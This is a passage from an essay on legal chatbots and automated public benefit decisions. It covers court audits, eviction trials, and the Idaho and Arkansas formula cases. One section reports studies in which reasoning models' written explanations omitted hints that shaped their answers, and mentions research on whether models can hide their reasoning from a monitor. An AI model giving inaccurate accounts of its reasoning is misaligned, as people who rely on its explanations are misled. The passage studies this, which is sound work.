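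Porcaro's class then audited a family law chatbot for Nevada's courts, covering 1,462 sessions. They rated 46% of its answers as helpful with a next step the user could take, and 1% as harmful, meaning they might hurt a user who followed them. One percent of 1,462 sessions is about 15. Porcaro asks whether that much harm is acceptable in order to help the other users, and says nobody has found the right balance yet. He also thinks users need more protection than better answers can give, so that someone who misreads the chatbot doesn't have to catch the mistake alone before filing papers in court.

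Commercial services have less reason to publish such results. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2025), charged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check them. According to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order requires it to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that it performs like a real lawyer. The case was about unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how good the documents were.

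### What a lawyer adds in an eviction case

A tenant would lose little by using a chatbot instead of a lawyer if lawyers made little difference. Researchers have tested how much difference lawyers make by offering them to randomly chosen tenants.

*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports the largest such trial, run in Memphis, where 91% of landlords but only 5% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases. A lottery offered free lawyers to 307 tenants, while 833 got only a little information about their rights, so the trial roughly compares legal representation with basic information.

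Within 180 days, courts ordered the eviction of 61% of the tenants without lawyers. Having a lawyer cut that share by about 23 percentage points, but the benefit depended heavily on the city's emergency rent programme, which offered landlords the full arrears if they dropped the case. While the programme was running, lawyers cut eviction orders by about 37 points. After it closed, the estimated reduction was 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance, though lawyers could still delay quick evictions.

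These results are preliminary. One author received money from the rent programme's grant, and his partner worked for the charity that ran the scheme, but the main comparison is hard to distort because it relies on a lottery and court records.

A chatbot could tell a tenant about rent assistance and go through the application with him. That might achieve part of what the Memphis lawyers did, but probably not all of it. Caspi and Rafkin cite research showing that rent assistance by itself also has only small effects on evictions. Perhaps someone has to get the money approved before the hearing and make sure the landlord then drops the case.

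Other trials give mixed results. In the first, in New York City's Housing Court, 22% of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of those without. A later evaluation of New York's right to a lawyer, which covered 727,703 cases but wasn't randomised, also found large benefits, according to Smart Cities Dive.

More than a decade ago, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran a trial that comes closer to the choice between a lawyer and a chatbot. All the tenants, who were in Massachusetts, first attended a clinic of one to two hours on how evictions work. Some were then offered a lawyer for the whole case, and the rest got limited help. The trial found no evidence that full representation made a very large difference. Caspi and Rafkin describe the findings of this trial and another by the same team as conflicting, and each trial covered fewer than 200 households. For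 some tenants, good self-help may achieve much of what a lawyer does, but a class taught by people who know the local court differs from a chatbot.

Help with drafting, one of the things chatbots do most fluently, may be worth less than it seems. In one California court, tenants who had help writing their response to an eviction claim did no better in the end than others, although the study wasn't randomised. New York has had better results with trained non-lawyers who support tenants at court.

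Tenants also value lawyers for more than the result. After the rent programme closed, Memphis applicants wanted $691 on average to give up the chance of a lawyer, about double what a lawyer cost. When asked why, 63% mentioned less stress and 56% mentioned help with negotiating, while only 39% thought a lawyer could fight the eviction in court.

### Compared with no advice

Most people with a legal problem don't have a lawyer as an alternative to a chatbot. Hagan and Groff (2024), in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*, cite an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal needs. Georgia's schools suspend or expel more than 130,000 students a year, while Georgia Appleseed gives legal services to about 300 families. For a parent with a school disciplinary hearing within days, a chatbot's answer that gets federal law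 right but leaves out the local procedure may be much better than no help.

The shortage is partly a political choice. In England and Wales, UCL's *Justice system failing to meet people's needs* blames cuts to legal aid and wider underfunding for leaving people to handle complex cases alone. AI could ease the shortage without replacing advisers. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests automating transcription and document processing to give staff more time for clients.

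Better information may not be enough either. In *An AI chatbot can explain your rights*, Malik (2026) imagines a woman whose chatbot explains her rights and writes to her landlord. She still doesn't know where to file her papers, and the chatbot can't make the landlord negotiate or keep an agreement.

No published trial appears to have compared case outcomes between people given a chatbot for a legal problem and people given nothing. Escher and colleagues also conclude that it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help at all. Such a trial would be practical. Researchers would need about 380 tenants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in eviction orders from 61% to 51%, and Memphis had 833 tenants for whom no lawyer was available.

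The nearest comparison comes from American federal courts, where Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation rose most in cases that require a lot of drafting, which fits the idea that chatbots contributed.

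Cohen-Sasson then used features of the writing to pick out complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these, compared with 53.6% of other complaints that people had written themselves. The AI-style complaints cited more law but were no more likely to win.

This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. People who might have given up on a weak claim before chatbots existed can now file it. Some people with good claims may also have got into court for the first time, and the comparison can't show what would have happened to them if they hadn't filed. The method identifies AI use only by writing style, so it will have misclassified some complaints.

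Users are much more positive. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. Among posts that described a clear result, favourable accounts outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1. But people like to report victories, and nobody verified these accounts. A user who accepted too small a settlement on a chatbot's advice might count it as a success. Favourable accounts were about half as common when the other side had a lawyer (26%) as when neither side did (50%), and most landlords in eviction cases have a lawyer.

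Chatbots may also harm people who never used one. JUSTICE reports that advice organisations are struggling with the amount of AI-written material that clients bring them. County court claims in England and Wales rose by 30% between late 2022 and late 2025, although the recovery from the pandemic may explain much of that. If the extra paperwork lengthens the queues, a tenant who isn't online will wait longer to see an adviser but still have to meet the same deadline.

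## Whether people can learn the reasons for a decision and contest it

The disabled man whose home help fell from 32 hours a week to 24 can ask for a review. To win, he has to show that something went wrong, so he needs to know why the number changed. If the letter says only that the program assessed him at 24 hours, he can reply only that 24 isn't enough. But if it explains that he lost eight hours because the nurse recorded that he uses a hoist to get out of bed, he can answer that the hoist broke in March.

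### Three sources of opacity

Opacity has different causes, which need different remedies. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three of them:

- A company or government keeps the workings secret, to protect a product or itself.
- The workings are available, but most people don't have the technical knowledge to read code or equations.
- A machine learning model combines so many factors, in such complicated ways, that even an expert with full access can't follow how it reached a result.

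A court can order an agency to disclose a secret formula, and an expert can explain an equation to a client, but neither step helps much when the agency uses a model that nobody can interpret.

Simple software can still be opaque. Suppose the nurse's program adds 3 points for someone who can't wash alone and grants 24 hours for a total between 20 and 25. If the agency publishes its points table, the man's daughter can check the total. If the agency keeps the table secret, she can't, however simple the program is. Publishing the table may not be enough. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, point out that layers of regulation and frequent policy changes make rule-based benefit systems hard for applicants to follow.

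### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

Around 2011, Idaho cut the support budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. The money came from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked the state how it had calculated the new budgets. He told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that the state replied that this was a trade secret. The ACLU sued, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

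The budget software described by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) was a spreadsheet. An assessor filled in a form of about six pages, and the software assigned a dollar amount to each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers.

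Anyone who can add can follow this, but the amounts don't show why being her age should cost her $3,190.68. To find out whether the amounts made sense, Eppink's experts also had to examine the data behind them, and they found serious faults:

- The state had started with 3,512 people's records, but its software could use only 733 of them. Many of the rest had mismatched ID numbers, missing information or impossible figures, including one budget of $24 million.
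- The usable records underrepresented one region of the state.
- Idaho's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, which meant hundreds of people.
- The state knew that it should recalculate the formula every year, but had not done so. It had never checked how many people had inadequate budgets.

The state answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that this could be true even if hundreds of people still had too little.

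Participants could once ask a person to reconsider the tool's figure, and 62% of the budgets went up after reconsideration. The state had abolished this step, which was evidently catching errors. As with the Australian reviews, the 62% is not the tool's error rate.

The officials could not explain the formula either. When Eppink asked them under oath how it turned the answers into a budget, each said a colleague would know, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Testing the formula cost his side about $50,000, which hardly any client could have paid alone.

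### What participants needed besides the formula

Even with the formula, participants had little chance of winning an appeal. A programme manager would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. The agency also didn't tell people why it had turned them down. A service coordinator testified that preparing an appeal took many hours and that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. In 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative.

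Assessors also scored people's abilities in a 20-page booklet and copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A mistake of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could see parts of the booklet but could not use it at a hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales and wanted to stop people preparing for the test.

Winmill decided the case under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. To apply it, American courts weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would help; and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Here people could lose the care that kept them at home, and mistakes were likely. He thought a court order limiting who saw the booklet could largely protect the publisher.

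He held that the tool was so unreliable that this alone violated due process. He ordered the state to plan better testing, define "health and safety", let participants use the booklet at hearings, and find each of them a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also rejected the state's third draft notice, because it let an assessor tick a box saying she had verified a change without explaining how. For example, if a neighbour had told her that a participant could now dress himself, the participant would never have learned what he had to disprove.

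Winning the case did not fix the system quickly. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the two sides settled in 2016, but the state had not introduced a fair replacement by 2024, when the court appointed an official to speed things up. The state had meanwhile considered another assessment tool, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled against that secrecy too.

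### Arkansas and the missing diagnoses

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care people received. Disabled people who sued the state said that it had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). During the litigation, their advocates discovered that the company implementing the formula had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A client who saw his hours fall could hardly have found out alone that the software had mishandled his diagnosis.

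The courts ruled mainly on what the state had told people. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state had not given clients adequate notice of how it now set their hours, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports. But Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records that the plaintiff lost her separate claim about the lack of ascertainable standards. In May 2018 a state judge barred the formula because the public notice of the rule change had not properly described it. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* explains that the ban would last only until the state adopted the rule correctly. The state could therefore have brought back the same formula, with its errors, after publishing a better notice.

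Arkansas argued that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, although clients said the state had produced no evidence. The state also had limited ability to return to those decisions. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal official told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in setting hours of care.

Brant Fries, a professor whose assessment systems several states have adopted, defends formulas that clients can't follow, but he also advises states to let people adjust the results. He says Arkansas ignored this advice. In the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he compares the formulas to his washing machine, which isn't simple either. But he can see whether his clothes come out clean, and he can buy another machine if they don't. A man with too few hours of care can't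 tell whether the formula failed or worked as its designers intended.

A simpler formula did not solve the problem. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the clients' side, says the replacement found 30% of participants ineligible and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The dispute has since reached Nebraska. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities lost funding after the state adopted a tool from interRAI, a research network to which Fries belongs. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026) describes a lawsuit that asks a court to stop the state from using its current process until that process meets due process requirements.

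### Whether people know their own reasons

Defenders of automation object that people are opaque too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices are often giving a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way.

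If they are right, a nurse's explanation may be sincere but wrong. The judges who gave longer sentences after a football defeat presumably believed the legal reasons they gave. It would then be a double standard to require only software to give a true account of its reasoning. If an unreadable model protected more children than a readable one, rejecting it would leave some children in danger for the sake of explanations that people can't reliably give either.

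Software is also easier than people to test for discrimination. Kugelmass had to leave 640 voicemail messages to show that New York therapists as a group treated callers differently by race. A researcher with access to a booking program could send it the same request in an afternoon using a thousand pairs of names that suggest different races.

This is a strong objection, but the stockings experiment probably exaggerates the problem for official decisions. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. An official who refuses a claim because the applicant earns $200 too much very likely knows why she refused it.

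A stated reason is also useful even when it isn't the real one. Suppose the nurse cut the man's hours because he swore at her, but wrote that he can dress himself. If he can't, he can prove it, and the decision should be overturned whatever her motive was. The false explanation protects her only if he can dress himself, and then the fairest test is whether she gave more hours to politer clients with the same abilities.

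The man can also question the nurse. If he tells her that the daughter who helps him at night is moving away, she can see why that matters even if the form has no box for it, and she can change her decision. If she refuses to listen, her employer can discipline her. A fixed program can be run again with corrected facts, but it can use only the kinds of facts its designers planned for. A language model could take the daughter's move into account, but it might also change its decision for any client who argued long enough, and only the agency could be held accountable for what the model decided.

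These advantages depend on the person having some power. Eppink said that the people who heard appeals in Idaho thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula, so it made no difference that a participant could talk to them.

### Explanations from language models

A language model will give an agency a reason for any answer, but the reason may omit something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning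 did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It gave a plausible account of how someone would do the sum rather than how it had done it, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

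Newer models have replaced all of these and may give better explanations. A model's written reasoning can also reveal more on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that when models had to write out their steps to solve a problem, they struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that read those steps.

An incomplete explanation can lead a client to waste an appeal. Suppose a model refuses a woman's claim partly because of her address, but the letter gives only a missing payslip as the reason. She finds the payslip, and the model refuses her again. The agency could detect this without relying on the model's explanation by rerunning the claim with only the address changed. The tenant with the eviction notice is in a better position. If the chatbot names the rule it used and shows how it counted the days, he can ask a court clerk to check both, even if the chatbot really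 arrived at the date some other way.

### What the law requires an explanation to contain

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that American procedural rights had not kept up with software. Her examples included Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system, causing the state to deny Medicaid to some pregnant women. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules that produced each decision, and that officials who hear appeals explain how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to test their software and open it to public scrutiny.

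With an audit trail, Eppink would have had an answer to the first question in minutes. An audit trail is less useful for explaining a machine learning score, because a list of 200 inputs doesn't show which of them affected the score.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

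For the disabled man, such an explanation might be that he would have kept 32 hours if the form had recorded that he needs help getting out of bed. He could check that without knowing any mathematics. But several changes might have restored his hours, and an agency could mention one he can't dispute and leave out the one that would correct its mistake. A list of all the answers that differ from last year's would be harder to manipulate.

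The court also ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Idaho's flat refusal would have been unlawful under this rule. The ruling applies only to decisions that count as automated under the GDPR, though since the SCHUFA case these include scores that another organisation relies on heavily.

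### Officials who surrender their discretion

British public law offers a different ground of challenge. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she must exercise it herself. She may not "fetter" it by following a policy blindly, or let someone else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

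In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) argue that the same principle could apply to an official who unthinkingly follows a program. The official might also break the law by ignoring relevant evidence or failing to make adequate enquiries. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) add that relying blindly on an outside company's software could amount to handing the decision to its developers, which they say is "probably" unlawful. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

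The main difficulty for a person contesting a decision is proving that the official relied too heavily on the program. If the official overlooked a letter from the person's doctor, the person can complain about that without mentioning the program. But a person who believes the official approves whatever the program proposes needs figures on how often the official and her colleagues depart from it. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that agencies often don't collect or publish these figures.

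The principle also protects people only where the law gives the official discretion. Australia's aged care rules give the delegate no choice of funding level, so the Ombudsman asked for a change in the law. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* itself recommends barring staff from interfering with software that clearly outperforms them. An agency would need new legislation before it could follow this advice for a decision that Parliament had left to an official.

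### Checking official reasons by computer

Few clients can tell whether the reason in a decision letter is legally sound. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system to check this for California's food benefits. OpenAI's o1 language model translated the state's eligibility rules into formal logic, along with the reasons counties had given in 50 disputed cases from published appeal decisions. A separate program, which uses formal logic and no language model, then tested whether the reason, the facts and the outcome in each case were consistent with the rules.

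San Diego County stopped one man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment pay, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The program found the stated reason consistent with the decision. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the program reported a contradiction and named the rule.

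They reversed the outcome of each case in this way, and the program judged 97.7% of the examples correctly. It was worse at identifying the rule at issue. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

According to the paper's summary, the method reveals violations of the law, but the researchers created all the faulty examples themselves. A letter that approves someone because they have too much money also contains a much more obvious mistake than a real agency is likely to make. Because the same language model translated both the rules and the reasons, it could mistranslate both in the same way, and the logic program would then find no contradiction.

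Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest that agencies could run such checks before sending letters, and that lawyers could use them to prepare appeals. Both uses seem worth trying, but a letter can pass the check without helping the person who receives it. The man in San Diego said someone had told him his unemployment pay wouldn't count as income. The reason quoted from his notice contained no figures, so it could not have shown him that the county had counted that pay.
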